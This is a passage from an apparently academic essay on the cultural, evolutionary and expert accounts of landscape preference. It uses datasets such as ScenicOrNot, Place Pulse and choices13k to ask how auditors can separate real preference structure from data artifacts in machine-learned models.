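*Landschap Philia* dates a radical change in Western attitudes toward mountains to the seventeenth century. Before then, many educated Europeans thought mountains ugly or frightening, but later generations travelled to admire them. The change took about fifteen generations, far too few for natural selection to have reversed an inherited response across a whole population.

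The history may be less simple than that. *Landscape Preference and Perception*, a literature review from the 1990s, quotes a 1915 article by Hyde, who called it a general assumption that the Greeks and Romans cared little for rugged nature and that the love of mountains is modern. Most evidence about earlier attitudes comes from people who wrote books, and others, such as shepherds, may have felt differently. An evolutionist could add that mountains became less dangerous while people's underlying taste stayed the same. Appleton counts panoramic views as prospects, and travellers could begin to enjoy the view from a mountain pass once they no longer feared for their lives there.

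Attitudes to mountains also differ between societies. The Chinese word for landscape joins the characters for mountains and water. *Landschap Philia* contrasts Chinese esteem for mountains with the belief, common in traditional cultures, that demons haunted them. ScenicOrNot's volunteers gave mountains high scores, and Seresinhe's models learned to do the same. If the cultural account is right, those scores reflect modern British taste, which could change again.

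Such changes appear to be slow in at least one American town. Palmer (2024), in *The Perception of Landscape Visual Quality by Environmental Professionals and Local Citizens*, reports that opinions of the local scenery in Dennis, Massachusetts, had remained stable in follow-up studies after 10 and 20 years, although the population had grown substantially and the landscape had changed.

### Upbringing, work and shared interests

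The cultural account also predicts differences between groups living at the same time. Sonnenfeld's 1967 study fits this prediction, because his Inuit participants cared less for rugged land and vegetation than outsiders did. But the Inuit had grown up in a different environment as well as a different culture, and most of the outsiders working in the Arctic had chosen to go there. The differences Sonnenfeld found between Inuit villages are stronger evidence, because ancestry and climate explain them less easily.

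*Landscape Preference and Perception* reports that many of the groups Zube and Pitt compared in 1981 preferred landscapes similar to their home surroundings, and that native and non-native groups differed more than American and British groups did. Zube and Pitt also found that people in some cultures considered landscapes with man-made structures no less scenic than those without. For populations outside the West, this weakens one of the safest evolutionary predictions, that people prefer natural scenes to built ones.

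*Cultural and sub-cultural comparisons in preferences for natural settings* (Kaplan and Herbert, 1987) compared how landscape preferences vary with nationality and with a shared interest. 145 students in Michigan, 120 students in Western Australia and 74 members of the Wildflower Society of Western Australia each rated 60 colour slides of forest and open country in Western Australia from 1 to 5. The correlation between the two student groups' average ratings was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.81 between the two Australian groups and 0.65 between the Wildflower Society and the Americans.

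Wildflower Society members, Australian students and Americans all liked scenes with water and mature forest, and all three groups gave their lowest average, 1.5, to a bauxite mine. They disagreed more about land whose appeal depends on knowing the plants. Society members gave dry, rough-textured woodland an average of 3.20, compared with 2.74 from the Australian students and 2.61 from the Americans. For open land that people had visibly altered, including pine plantations, Society members gave the lowest average, 2.85, compared with 3.08 from the Australian students and 3.13 from the Americans. Pines are not native to Australia, and some local people resented them.

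The two Australian groups differed significantly on 33 of the 60 slides, and the two student groups on 28. An interest in wildflowers therefore divided people at least as much as living on different continents did, though it may not have caused the whole difference. The Society's members were also older than the students, and people who already love native bush are more likely to join.

Work and practical associations can have similar effects. Davoudi and Brooks cite evidence that farming or training in ecology changes how people see vegetation. They also describe how people in Britain objected to the bright yellow of oilseed rape as unnatural, while fields of flowers grown for petal confetti have become a visitor attraction. These examples come partly from newspapers, but they suggest that the same vivid colour can please or annoy people depending on why they think it is there.

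Direct tests of whether upbringing shapes landscape preference have given conflicting results. *Landscape Preference and Perception* describes a 1983 study by Lyons in which college students from different regions most preferred the type of landscape they knew best. In 1980, Wellman and Buhyoff found that people from widely separated regions judged landscapes in much the same way and did not favour their own region, even when told which landscapes came from it. Lyons's participants were considering where they would like to live, whereas Wellman and Buhyoff studied visual preference, and familiarity could easily matter more for choosing a home than for judging a view. But Hägerhäll, who also asked where people would like to live, found a strong match between preferences and childhood surroundings in only three of seven groups.

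*A Repertory Grid Test of the Claim That Sense of Landscape Naturalness Is Specific to Culture* provides evidence against a purely cultural account, on which even the idea of a natural landscape is a local invention. The participants were Euro-Canadians, Vuntut Gwich'in and Inuit from north Baffin Island, groups chosen for their very different beliefs about people's relation to nature. They judged which of nine landscape elements were alike and which were different. The groups' judgments differed slightly, but all three distinguished natural from man-made. This result does not refute the cultural account's claims about taste, because people who share the distinction can still disagree about whether they prefer the natural or the man-made.

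Some of what people learn about a landscape isn't visible. Hunziker, Buchecker and Hartig distinguish landscape as a physical space from landscape as a "place", whose meanings contribute to a society's identity. A local resident may value a dull field because a battle was fought there. If a volunteer rates an unlabelled photograph of the field, the battle can't affect the rating or the predictions of a model trained on that volunteer's ratings.

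### Culture on an inherited base

Most evolutionary theorists accept that culture matters, but they usually argue that it modifies an inherited base, as Falk and Balling say of the preference for savanna. *Landschap Philia* describes an influential version of this position by Bourassa, who adapted the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's three-part account of human development. Bourassa divided the sources of aesthetic experience into biological (inherited genetically), cultural (learned from society) and personal (particular to the individual).

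A simple sum makes the scheme more concrete. Let $s_{pl}$ be the score that person $p$, a member of group $g$, gives to landscape $l$. Then

$$s_{pl} = u_l + c_{gl} + d_{pl},$$

where $u_l$ is the part of the score common to all people, $c_{gl}$ is the group's departure from it, and $d_{pl}$ is the individual's departure from the group. If people everywhere would give a certain lake 6 on average, the British add half a point, and a keen angler adds 2 more, the angler's score is 8.5.

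The dispute between evolutionists and culturalists is hard to settle because ratings from one country let a researcher estimate the sum $u_l + c_{gl}$ but not its separate parts. Ratings from many countries would help, but even a universal preference need not be innate. The parts may also interact rather than simply add, and Bourassa acknowledged that the three-part scheme does not specify how its sources interact. For example, a culture might teach people to enjoy the fear that a cliff produces, and subtraction could not then separate the inherited response from the learned one.

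As with savanna, the evolutionists' reply can fit any result, since an inherited base is compatible with both love and dread of mountains. An audit of a British model needs only the total for Britain, so the cultural account matters here mainly because it implies that a total measured in Sweden, or in Britain in 1700, may be different.

### How officials score scenery

Expert rules specify how assessors must score a landscape, rather than explain why people like it. Under a rule that awards five points for prominent cliffs, assessors would have to award the points even if most people turned out to prefer low hills, until someone changed the rule.

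The US Bureau of Land Management (BLM) has a well-documented system for scoring the federal land it manages. Under BLM's *Visual Resource Inventory* (1986), staff divide the land into units of similar appearance, look at each unit from several important viewpoints and score it on seven factors. They may also give intermediate scores.

| Factor | Highest score | Middle score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
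| Landform | 5: high cliffs, spires, badlands, glaciers | 3: canyons, mesas, varied shapes | 1: low hills or flat valley floors |
| Vegetation | 5: many types in interesting patterns | 3: one or two main types | 1: little or no variety |
| Water | 5: clean-looking and dominant | 3: visible but not dominant | 0: absent or unnoticeable |
| Colour | 5: rich, varied or vivid | 3: some intensity or contrast | 1: muted |
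| Adjacent scenery | 5: greatly improves the view | 3: moderately improves it | 0: little or no influence |
| Scarcity | 5 or more: unique or very rare in the region | 3: distinctive | 1: fairly common |
| Human changes | 2: add variety and harmony | 0: add little, clash with nothing | −4: clash strongly |

The total normally falls between 0 and 32. A unit with 19 or more points receives an A, one with 12 to 18 a B, and one with 11 or fewer a C.

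The manual includes scores that a team of three gave to land near Moab, Utah, in August 1985. In the order of the table, one unit scored

$$4 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 19,$$

and received an A. Its neighbour in the list scored

$$4 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 0 = 18,$$

and received a B. The second unit had better surroundings and rarer features, and it equalled the first on landform, vegetation and colour. It missed an A because it had no water.

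The system is based on the premise that the land with "the most variety and most harmonious composition" has the greatest scenic value. This is close to the Kaplans' claim that people prefer complexity and coherence, although their review found much better support for coherence than for complexity. In *The analysis of perception via preference*, Kaplan (1985) objects more generally that systems for managing scenery depend on assumptions about what people value, and that experts may perceive a landscape quite differently from people without their training.

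BLM staff consider public opinion separately. They rate each area's "sensitivity" from factors such as the number and type of visitors and public controversy over proposed changes, then combine this rating with the scenic grade and the distance from which people see the land. For example, B-grade land close to a road goes into the second-highest of four classes if its sensitivity is high, but into the lowest if it is low.

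This separation suggests that the scenic grade is not meant to measure popularity. Yet the manual defines scenic quality as the "visual appeal" of a tract of land, which raises the question of whom the land should appeal to. If it should appeal to the public, each grade is a prediction that a survey could prove wrong. A survey cannot refute the grade if the land should appeal to a trained observer, and the question is then whether trained observers have any special authority over beauty.

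The form is also hard to use in an audit because its scores depend partly on information that a single photograph does not reliably show. Assessors compare each feature with similar ones in the same natural region, so a hill might earn more points on a plain than among mountains. They also give points for rarity and for scenery outside the unit. A model trained on photographs could disagree with the form because it lacks this information, even if it had learned exactly how people respond to what they see.

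### Weights from the public

*Landscape Preference and Perception* contrasts the expert approach with the psychophysical one, in which researchers collect public ratings and look for statistical relationships with physical features of the land. Psychophysical researchers estimate weights from people's responses, whereas experts choose the weights on a scoring form themselves. Seresinhe's elastic net was a psychophysical model in this sense.

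A simpler example uses the same ratings. Chang Chien (2024), in *Integrating expert-based objectivist and nonexpert-based subjectivist paradigms in landscape assessment*, averaged ScenicOrNot scores within 5-kilometre hexagons across Great Britain and compared them with four measures of wildness. These were the absence of modern human artefacts ($A$), the naturalness of the land cover ($N$), remoteness from mechanised access ($D$) and the ruggedness of the terrain ($R$). The fitted formula was

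$$\hat{s} = 4.61 + 0.45A + 0.50N - 0.05D + 0.30R.$$

The model accounted for 71% of the variation in average scenicness between hexagons. Remoteness contributed almost nothing, since the figure stayed at 71% without it. The fit is impressive for four measures, but averaging makes the task easier by removing most of the differences between individual photographs.

Chang Chien then allowed the weights to vary by place, which raised the figure to 83%. Ruggedness had a large weight in the Lake District and in the much flatter East of England, but a small one in some of the most rugged parts of the Scottish Highlands. Chang Chien suggests that people judge ruggedness relative to the local context. However, ScenicOrNot's volunteers saw photographs in random order and without local information, so they had little context. Ruggedness may instead have diminishing returns, so that the first hill adds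 more beauty than the tenth, or it may accompany different features in different regions. All three explanations fit the weights, which shows how hard it is to infer the cause of a preference from a psychophysical model.

### Do experts and the public agree?

Palmer's study in Dennis found very close agreement between residents and professionals. Sixty-nine residents, recruited from a random sample of registered voters, sorted 56 photographs of the town by scenic quality. Sixty-seven landscape architects and planners who worked for the US Army Corps of Engineers did the same. The groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96, even though the residents had colour prints and the professionals had black-and-white ones.

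Palmer also measured the areas and outlines of trees, water, buildings and other contents of each photograph to find the features behind the ratings. Ten measurements predicted 82% of the variation in each group's average ratings, but the ten were different for each group. The professionals' ten were mainly of natural features, while the residents' were more evenly divided between natural and built ones. Palmer concludes that the groups attended to different things. This difference is weak evidence for that conclusion, because with only 56 photographs and many related measurements, two different sets of measurements can predict almost the same ratings.

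The participants' comments offer some further support. Of the attributes residents mentioned when describing the worst scenes, 42% concerned development and 9% concerned naturalness or its absence. Among professionals, the figures were 29% and 24%. However, one person who calls a row of shops overdeveloped and another who calls it unnatural may be objecting to the same thing.

By contrast, Kaplan and Herbert report that an earlier study, by Buhyoff and colleagues in 1978, found almost no correlation between landscape architects' preferences and those of lay groups. Yet the architects could predict the lay groups' rankings quite accurately after reading descriptions of what those people liked. The choice of scenes may help explain the difference from Dennis, where a local committee picked photographs to represent the town's full range. Most people find a marsh prettier than a car park, so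 including both in a set raises the correlation.

The comparison most relevant to ScenicOrNot is a 2021 study of Wales by Chang Chien and two colleagues. The expert ratings came from LANDMAP, the official Welsh landscape inventory. Experts had divided the country into areas of similar character and graded the scenic quality of 1,986 of them as low, moderate, high or outstanding. The public ratings were 138,312 ScenicOrNot scores for 19,063 photographs from 1,716 of the areas. The table compares the two sets of ratings by landform, with expert percentages calculated from the published counts.

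| Landform | Graded outstanding by experts | Graded high or outstanding | Average public score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal waters | 44% | 94% | 5.65 |
| Coast | 37% | 92% | 5.46 |
| Inland water | 33% | 72% | 5.22 |
| Exposed upland or plateau | 18% | 54% | 5.11 |
| Upland valleys | 13% | 54% | 4.86 |
| Hills, lower plateau and scarp slopes | 6% | 59% | 4.61 |
| Lowland valleys | 8% | 59% | 4.60 |
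| Rolling lowland | 5% | 40% | 4.22 |
| Flat lowland | 7% | 39% | 3.89 |
| Developed but unbuilt land | 4% | 11% | 3.66 |
| Built land | 1% | 17% | 3.20 |

The public and the experts both put water and coast at the top and developed land at the bottom. Chang Chien concludes that they agree about the extremes and disagree more in the middle. Part of that disagreement comes from the method, which ranked landforms by their odds of receiving each grade separately. A landform can rank poorly for "high" because experts graded so much of it "outstanding". Combining the top two grades removes this problem and leaves a modest disagreement. The public scored both upland types above hills and lowland valleys, while experts gave hills and lowland valleys a slightly larger share of good grades. Experts were also divided about exposed upland, grading more of it "outstanding", but also more of it "low",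 than they did hills or lowland valleys.

The volunteers' scores for exposed upland varied widely too. Chang Chien measured the spread of scores within each area by Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of votes for score $i$. If everyone gives the same score, $H$ is 0, and if all ten scores are equally common it is about 3.3. Exposed uplands were concentrated around 3, which is the value for eight equally common scores. But the votes came from different photographs as well as different people, so a high figure could mean that volunteers disagreed or that the area contained both fine views and dull ones.

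Comparing averages by landform is a lenient test of agreement, because landform explained only about a third of the variation in public scores between areas. In later work, Chang Chien trained models to predict an area's expert grade from its ScenicOrNot scores and wildness measures, fitting one model to the grades from each of two separate groups of experts. The models predicted the correct grade for 67.3% and 74.5% of areas, with kappa values of 0.50 and 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Expert grades and public scores are clearly related, but neither could replace the other. They also measure somewhat different things, since "outstanding" in LANDMAP means of national or international importance, and a volunteer can give a photograph 9 out of 10 without judging the place to be that important.

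### Where the accounts differ

For Western raters today, the three accounts often make the same predictions for different reasons. The table lists these predictions, using the BLM form to represent expert rules.

| Subject | Evolutionary accounts | Cultural account | Expert rules | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Which preferences do people share, and how did these help survival? | Why do tastes differ between groups and periods? | How should an assessor grade this land? | The first two can compete; the third is a different question |
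| Water | People like it | People like it where they have learned to | Up to 5 points | All agree for Western raters |
| Mountains | Attractive for their views, unattractive if dangerous | Admired in some societies and periods | Up to 5 points for landform | Mostly agree for modern Britain; the first two may differ elsewhere |
| Half-open land | People everywhere like it | People like it where parks and pastoral art are familiar | No points for openness itself | The first two agree for Britain and differ elsewhere |
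| Buildings | Less attractive than nature | Depends on the group and what the building means to it | From 2 points to −4, depending on harmony | Disagree about buildings that suit their setting |
| Variety | Attractive, according to the Kaplans | Depends on knowledge and tradition | Raises several scores | The Kaplans and the experts agree |
| Rater's upbringing | Modifies a shared preference | Shapes the preference itself | Should make no difference | The first two differ mainly in degree |
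| Rarity in the region | No clear prediction | No general prediction | Up to 5 points, or more with written justification | Only expert rules apply |

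## Telling structure from artifact when culture shapes both

British volunteers gave mountains high scores on ScenicOrNot. Evolutionary accounts, cultural accounts and expert rules can all explain this, but so can the way people made the dataset. Geograph's photographers may have climbed mountains mostly on clear days, and ScenicOrNot may have attracted keen walkers. The second premise of the argument for a theory audit is that such artifacts leave a different pattern in a model than structure does, so an auditor can recognise them. Whether this is true depends on how the artifact got into the ratings.

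### How artifacts enter the ratings

The ScenicOrNot dataset sampled Great Britain evenly by area, but British mountains are mostly green, wet and treeless. Workman and colleagues found that "loch" and "beinn", the Gaelic for mountain, stood out in the titles and captions of the most scenic photographs. A model trained on the dataset may reward the look of the Scottish Highlands rather than ruggedness in general. If so, its scores would be unreliable for other kinds of mountain, such as the dry ranges of central Spain.

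Place Pulse 2.0, a collection of street scenes that volunteers compared in pairs, covers continents unevenly. *Deep Learning the City* (Dubey, Naik and colleagues, 2016) describes its 110,988 Google Street View images from 56 cities, 22 of them in Europe and three in Africa. Fewer than 5% of the images show African streets. A model trained on this collection has little chance to learn what makes one African street more beautiful than another, so it will tend to score them by features that predict votes elsewhere. Its errors in Africa could be large and still barely affect its accuracy on a random held-out sample, because about 95% of that sample would come from other continents.

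Framing and weather also affect ratings. A commenter on mySociety's launch announcement (2009) complained that the site compared "merely the quality of the photographers". Warwick Business School's Data Science Lab, which now runs the site, asks people on the rating page, *Scenic Or Not*, to rate "the scenicness of the place, not the skill of the photographer". But visitors know the place only from the photograph, so they can't fully comply. Workman and colleagues also searched for the crop of each photograph that their network scored highest. In one case, cropping out some vehicles raised the predicted score for the same place from 5.0 to 7.3.

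Such an artifact makes the score vary between photographs of the same place. An auditor can test for this without a theory of beauty by scoring pictures of one view taken in different weather or with different framing. Some of these pictures may already exist, since Geograph supplied far more photographs than ScenicOrNot used. But photographs from the same square kilometre may show different views, so someone would have to match them by view first.

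The choice of raters can have a less visible effect. Dubey and colleagues recruited volunteers through media coverage and through Facebook advertisements aimed at English speakers with interests such as online games, architecture and urban planning. Of the 81,630 people who took part, about 31% were in the United States and 22% in India. Thirty people made more than 1,000 comparisons each, and one made 7,168. The team did not ask about age or gender because the Place Pulse 1.0 study had found that age, gender and location did not drive people's preferences. But that study used images of only four Western cities (New York, Boston, Linz and Salzburg), so it is weak evidence that people agree about the 56 cities on six continents that Dubey and colleagues studied.

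If the rater pool's preferences differ from the target population's, the model's scores will differ in the same direction. An auditor can't distinguish this difference from structure using the model's responses alone, because the model is reproducing preferences that some people really have and that a domain theory may well predict.

The wording of the survey question matters too. Place Pulse volunteers picked one of six questions, such as "Which place looks safer?" or "Which place looks more beautiful?", and answered it for random pairs of images. Networks trained on the answers to one question predicted the answers to others fairly well. This may be because the same streets are safe, lively and beautiful, or because people form one overall impression of a street and use it to answer whichever question they picked. In the second case, a model trained on the answers would rate a street as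 more beautiful because it looked safe or rich. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing models trained on different questions about the same images.

ScenicOrNot collected only ratings of scenicness, so its data do not allow that comparison. The site also presented rating as a game, with an invitation to "pit your aesthetic judgements against other users". Players who tried to match the crowd would have given conventional scores, and a model trained on those scores would underestimate how much people disagree.

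### Present in the data, but perhaps unused

An artifact in a dataset matters to an audit only if the model uses it. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, tested separately whether an artifact was present and whether a model used it. The dataset was GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models to reason. Its makers cut passages out of real documents and had a language model write plausible wrong replacements. The right answer is therefore the only one written by a human, so a model might learn to pick whichever answer sounds human.

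Xin first checked whether the difference was detectable. The test used a simple classifier based only on five surface statistics of each answer, such as the share of rare words. For a randomly chosen pair of right and wrong answers, the classifier rated the right one as more likely to be genuine 56.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the artifact was present but faint.

To find out whether a model would use the difference in style, Xin trained one copy of a small language model on the original questions and another on questions whose answers had all been rewritten in the same way to remove that difference. Both copies then took two versions of a test, one with only rewritten answers and one with a wrong answer restored to its original wording. A model that relied on style should have done worse on the second version. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the copy trained on the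 original questions and by 2.7 points for the other, so training on data with the artifact had apparently not made the model depend on it.

This is weak evidence that the artifact was harmless. Xin trained each copy once, for only 60 steps, and both scored under 30% on the original questions, where guessing would have given 25%. Models that had learned so little had probably not learned many shortcuts either. The test is also questionable because a machine had written the restored answer, and it isn't clear why a model that favoured human text would choose it.

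The two-step design is still useful for landscapes. Workman found that highly rated photographs contain more blue, so a model could use sky colour to predict ratings. To show that a model does use it, researchers would have to change the sky and see whether the score changes, or train a second model on photographs with similar skies and compare the two.

### British mountains and the target population

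Suppose British volunteers love mountains because earlier generations learned to admire them from Romantic painting. Even if that preference is an artifact of British culture, whether it is an artifact of the model depends on whose values the model is supposed to represent.

When a British agency uses a model to decide which views to protect, the target population is the people of Britain. If they generally share the volunteers' love of mountains, the pattern holds beyond the dataset and is structure. This is true even though the preference came from painting, just as it would be if the preference had evolved on the savanna. The agency would still have to check that the volunteers resemble other Britons, which it cannot do from the anonymous ScenicOrNot data.

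Suppose a company sells the same model as a guide to what people everywhere find beautiful. The high scores for mountains come from a decision to collect ratings in Britain, and they are structure only if people elsewhere agree. The evidence for that is incomplete. The five indigenous groups in Hägerhäll's experiment generally preferred flatter land, but the researchers had asked where they would like to live. If a worldwide survey of scenic beauty gave a similar result, the high scores for mountains would be an artifact in the company's use of the model, though they would still be structure in the agency's.

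Knowing the cause of a preference helps to predict where people won't share it. If the British like mountains because of the views, as Appleton's theory suggests, people in most countries should like them too. If they like mountains because of Romantic painting, people who grew up with other traditions should like them less. A domain theory can therefore suggest which populations to survey before anyone uses a model abroad.

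Culture complicates the British case as well, because it may have shaped the photographs along with the raters. A photographer who has grown up with romantic pictures of mountains may wait for good light and put a lake in the foreground, but photograph a beet field only to fill a square on the map. The extra score that mountains receive then has two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{place}} + \Delta_{\text{photograph}}.$$

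Suppose that mountain photographs average 2 points more than photographs of farmland, but would average only 1.5 points more if photographers took equal care over both. For a British target population, 1.5 points are structure and half a point is an artifact. Both parts come from the same artistic tradition, so knowing that the pattern is "cultural" doesn't separate them. Comparing the model with a cultural theory wouldn't either, because the theory predicts high scores for both mountains and picturesque compositions. This is a problem for the second premise, which assumes that artifacts won't look like anything the theories predict.

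One might object that defining artifacts relative to a target population makes the distinction between structure and artifact arbitrary. Modelers could avoid calling an embarrassing pattern an artifact by declaring that their model represents "people who used ScenicOrNot before March 2015".

Changing the target population can turn an artifact into structure only if the artifact comes from the choice of raters. Many artifacts have other sources. Website visitors who scored a hill from a sunny photograph would presumably score it lower if they saw it in drizzle, so a model that rewards good weather in the photograph is wrong about the hill even for those visitors.

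For those artifacts, the distinction from structure depends on the target population but is not arbitrary. A poll of Scottish voters can be accurate for Scotland and badly biased for the United Kingdom. The poll's purpose determines the target population, and whether the sample represents that population is a question of fact. Auditors need to name the target population before they see a model's results, or they could pick whichever population makes the model look best.

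The objection is partly right, because a model's purpose doesn't always determine whose preferences count. For a proposed wind farm in the Welsh hills, the target population could be people in the nearest villages, the walkers who visit, or everyone in Wales. People with different interests in the project will disagree about which to choose, and no theory of landscape preference can settle the disagreement.

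The second premise therefore holds for only some artifacts. An auditor may be able to detect an artifact of framing or weather from a model's responses to well-chosen photographs. But the auditor can't tell from those responses whether the rater pool was unrepresentative, and can find out only by asking the target population.

### Place Pulse and a model for everyone

In *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 200 people each in Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States. The survey, called SPECS (Street Perception Evaluation Considering Socioeconomics), asked participants to compare pairs drawn from 400 street images, 80 each from Santiago, Amsterdam, Abuja, Singapore and San Francisco. They answered the six Place Pulse questions and four new ones, such as which place they would rather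 live near. The researchers converted the choices into scores from 0 to 10 and compared them with the predictions of a widely used type of model, a neural network trained on Place Pulse 2.0.

The network's median score was higher than people's on all four positive qualities, by 15% for safety and by 70% for beauty, with wealth and liveliness in between. Its median was 32% lower for "boring" and about 1% higher for "depressing", though the difference for "depressing" was not statistically significant. Quintana and colleagues conclude that a one-size-fits-all model can distort local perceptions and recommend training with local data.

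The gap between people's median score and the network's may come largely from the two scales. People's scores depend on wins and losses within the set of 400 images. Whenever one image wins, another loses, so the scores centre near the middle of the scale even if every street is lovely. The network learned to tell the top 5% of Place Pulse images from the bottom 5%, and its score is ten times the probability that an image belongs to the top group. An 8.5 for beauty therefore means that the network assigns an 85% probability to the street belonging to the top group rather than the bottom one, not that people would give the street 8.5.

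The choice of images may have widened the gap. The SPECS team used good-quality daytime pictures taken in clear weather, mainly in city centres, while Dubey and colleagues sampled Place Pulse locations on a grid across each city. If the SPECS streets are prettier than a typical Place Pulse street, a network trained on Place Pulse should score them highly.

Results for individual cities are harder to explain by a constant difference in scale. The network's median for "depressing" was 31% above people's for Abuja and 37% below for San Francisco. Some of this could still be exaggeration, since a network trained on extremes may stretch differences that people also see. Comparing how the network and the participants rank the 400 images would avoid the problem of scale and better test whether the network has learned the wrong preferences.

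SPECS also suggests that people judge their own city differently from others. Participants in Santiago rated the other cities 0.48 standard deviations more beautiful than their own, whereas those around Amsterdam rated their own city more beautiful than the rest. But participants from all five countries combined gave Amsterdam the highest median rating on every positive quality, so the Dutch participants may simply have agreed with everyone else that Amsterdam is attractive. To isolate the effect of living there, one would compare residents' and outsiders' ratings of the same streets.

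The evidence for differences between demographic groups is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The team reports eight significant differences between groups defined by gender, age, income, education or ethnicity. With five characteristics, ten questions, and six samples (five countries and all of them combined), up to 300 comparisons were possible. If the researchers had run all of them at the usual 5% threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons, they could have expected about 15 significant results by chance alone. Small groups ruled out some comparisons, but the eight differences could still be due to chance.

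Asking a general-purpose AI model for a neutral judgement may not avoid the choice of a population. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, had three such models describe 3,000 street scenes from around the world, once with no stated perspective and once from the perspective of each of seven regions. They converted the descriptions to lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured the distances between them. The neutral descriptions were closer to the European and North American versions (0.134) than to the other six regions' versions (0.174 on average). When the models scored the scenes, the regional instructions changed beauty scores less than wealth or safety scores.

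These distances suggest that when the target population is unstated, the models produce something close to their own version of a Western view. The distances don't show how far the models are from any actual population, because a model's imitation of a sub-Saharan African perspective is not a survey of sub-Saharan Africans.

### Two datasets of risky choice

Research on gambling choices provides a clearer case. Models trained on different groups of people made different predictions, and domain theory helped to find out why. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared two datasets of choices between pairs of gambles. One covered 150 problems and came from laboratory experiments with 446 participants at two Israeli universities. The other, choices13k, covered more than 13,000 problems and came from 14,711 American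 workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The researchers trained neural networks to predict the share of people who would choose each gamble, then tested them on both datasets. The table shows the published errors converted to typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points.

| Network | Error on laboratory test problems | Error on online test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
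| Trained on online choices | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Trained on laboratory choices, with added noise | 12.0 | 12.4 |

Each of the first two networks did better on held-out problems from its own dataset than on problems from the other. Someone with only choices13k would have seen a network that generalised well to new problems, and might have taken its predictions for a general theory of human choice.

Thomas and colleagues looked for features of the gambles that predicted where the two networks disagreed. In a linear model, basic features such as the payoffs and probabilities explained 12% of the variation in disagreement. Adding features from earlier psychological and economic research raised this to 58%. SHAP, a popular automatic method for explaining neural networks, did not readily recover those added features.

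One of the most informative features was stochastic dominance. A gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff, and a better chance of reaching some. For example, a 90% chance of \$96, a 5% chance of \$14 and a 5% chance of \$12 dominates an 85% chance of \$96, a 5% chance of \$90 and a 10% chance of \$12. In 95% of such problems, participants chose the dominant gamble 84% to 100% of the time in the laboratory and 62% to 97% of the time online.

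Hardly anyone would knowingly choose a dominated gamble, so the team suspected that the online choices contained more random error. They added two kinds of noise to the laboratory network's predictions. Some people guess, and the rest choose less decisively than the laboratory participants did. If the laboratory network predicts that a share $p$ of people will choose a gamble, the adjusted prediction is

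$$p' = 0.276 \times 0.5 + 0.724 \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.624\,\ell}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The researchers estimated the constants from the online choices. With these constants, a $p$ of 95% becomes a $p'$ of about 76%. This adjustment cut the laboratory network's error on online problems from 16.6 points to 12.4, close to the 11.4 of the network trained on online choices, so the two constants accounted for most of the difference between the networks. But the estimate that 27.6% of workers guessed comes from a model that assumes guessing, not from observing the workers.

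This is a good precedent for a theory audit, because concepts from the field helped researchers find a likely artifact that held-out tests had missed. But they also had a second dataset and an unusually uncontroversial theory. No landscape theory contains a principle as widely accepted as "take the better chance of every prize". The nearest equivalent might be a few easy comparisons, such as an unspoiled lake against a rubbish tip. If a fifth of volunteers preferred the tip, an auditor could reasonably suspect careless clicking and estimate how far it had pulled the other scores toward the middle.

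Whether the noise in choices13k is an artifact again depends on the target population and what one wants to predict. It is an artifact if the goal is a theory of what people choose when they pay attention, but structure if the goal is a model of how Mechanical Turk workers behave. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well language models simulate human responses, uses choices13k and prompts the language model to answer as a US-based Mechanical Turk worker. A model that always avoided dominated gambles would simulate those workers inaccurately.

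Laboratory participants are not necessarily a better guide to other people than Mechanical Turk workers are. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which laboratory participants often failed to follow instructions and Mechanical Turk workers did better on an attention check. The two groups also differed in country, occupation and pay.

Some structure is still detectable in choices13k despite the noise. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a computer search for formulas that fit the dataset's choices. The search rediscovered two established theories: expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, and prospect theory, in which they also distort the probabilities. An artifact can make a model's predictions too moderate even when the general form of people's preferences can still be recovered.

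### When raters divide into camps

Averaging ratings can give a model a pattern that matches none of the raters. Suppose half of the volunteers give a bleak moor 9 and half give it 3. The moor's average is 6, the same as a pleasant pasture that everyone rates 6. A model trained on averages will learn to score the two alike, and an auditor who sees only the scores cannot tell that the volunteers disagreed about the moor.

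Pairwise choices have the same problem. Suppose that for 60% of people the moor has a Bradley-Terry score of 2 and a wood has 0, while for the other 40% the scores are reversed. A person in the first group chooses the moor with probability 0.88, and a person in the second with probability 0.12. Overall, the moor wins about 58% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model can fit this figure exactly by putting the moor 0.3 above the wood, but that describes a population of nearly indifferent people, when both groups have strong preferences.

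With three landscapes, camps can also produce circular preferences. Imagine three camps of equal size with the following rankings:

- lake, pasture, castle
- pasture, castle, lake
- castle, lake, pasture

Suppose each person ranks a lake, a pasture and a castle consistently, but two-thirds of people prefer the lake to the pasture, two-thirds the pasture to the castle, and two-thirds the castle to the lake. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would give all three the same score and predict a 50% chance for either option in every comparison.

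Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a model that allows for several rankings. It sets the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1 - \alpha_k}{1 + e^{-(r_{ik} - r_{jk})}}\right],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of ranking $k$, $r_{ik}$ is the score of option $i$ in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of choices made at random. The inclusion of $\alpha_k$ helps to separate disagreement from guessing, since both push the overall percentages toward 50. With one ranking and no guessing, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

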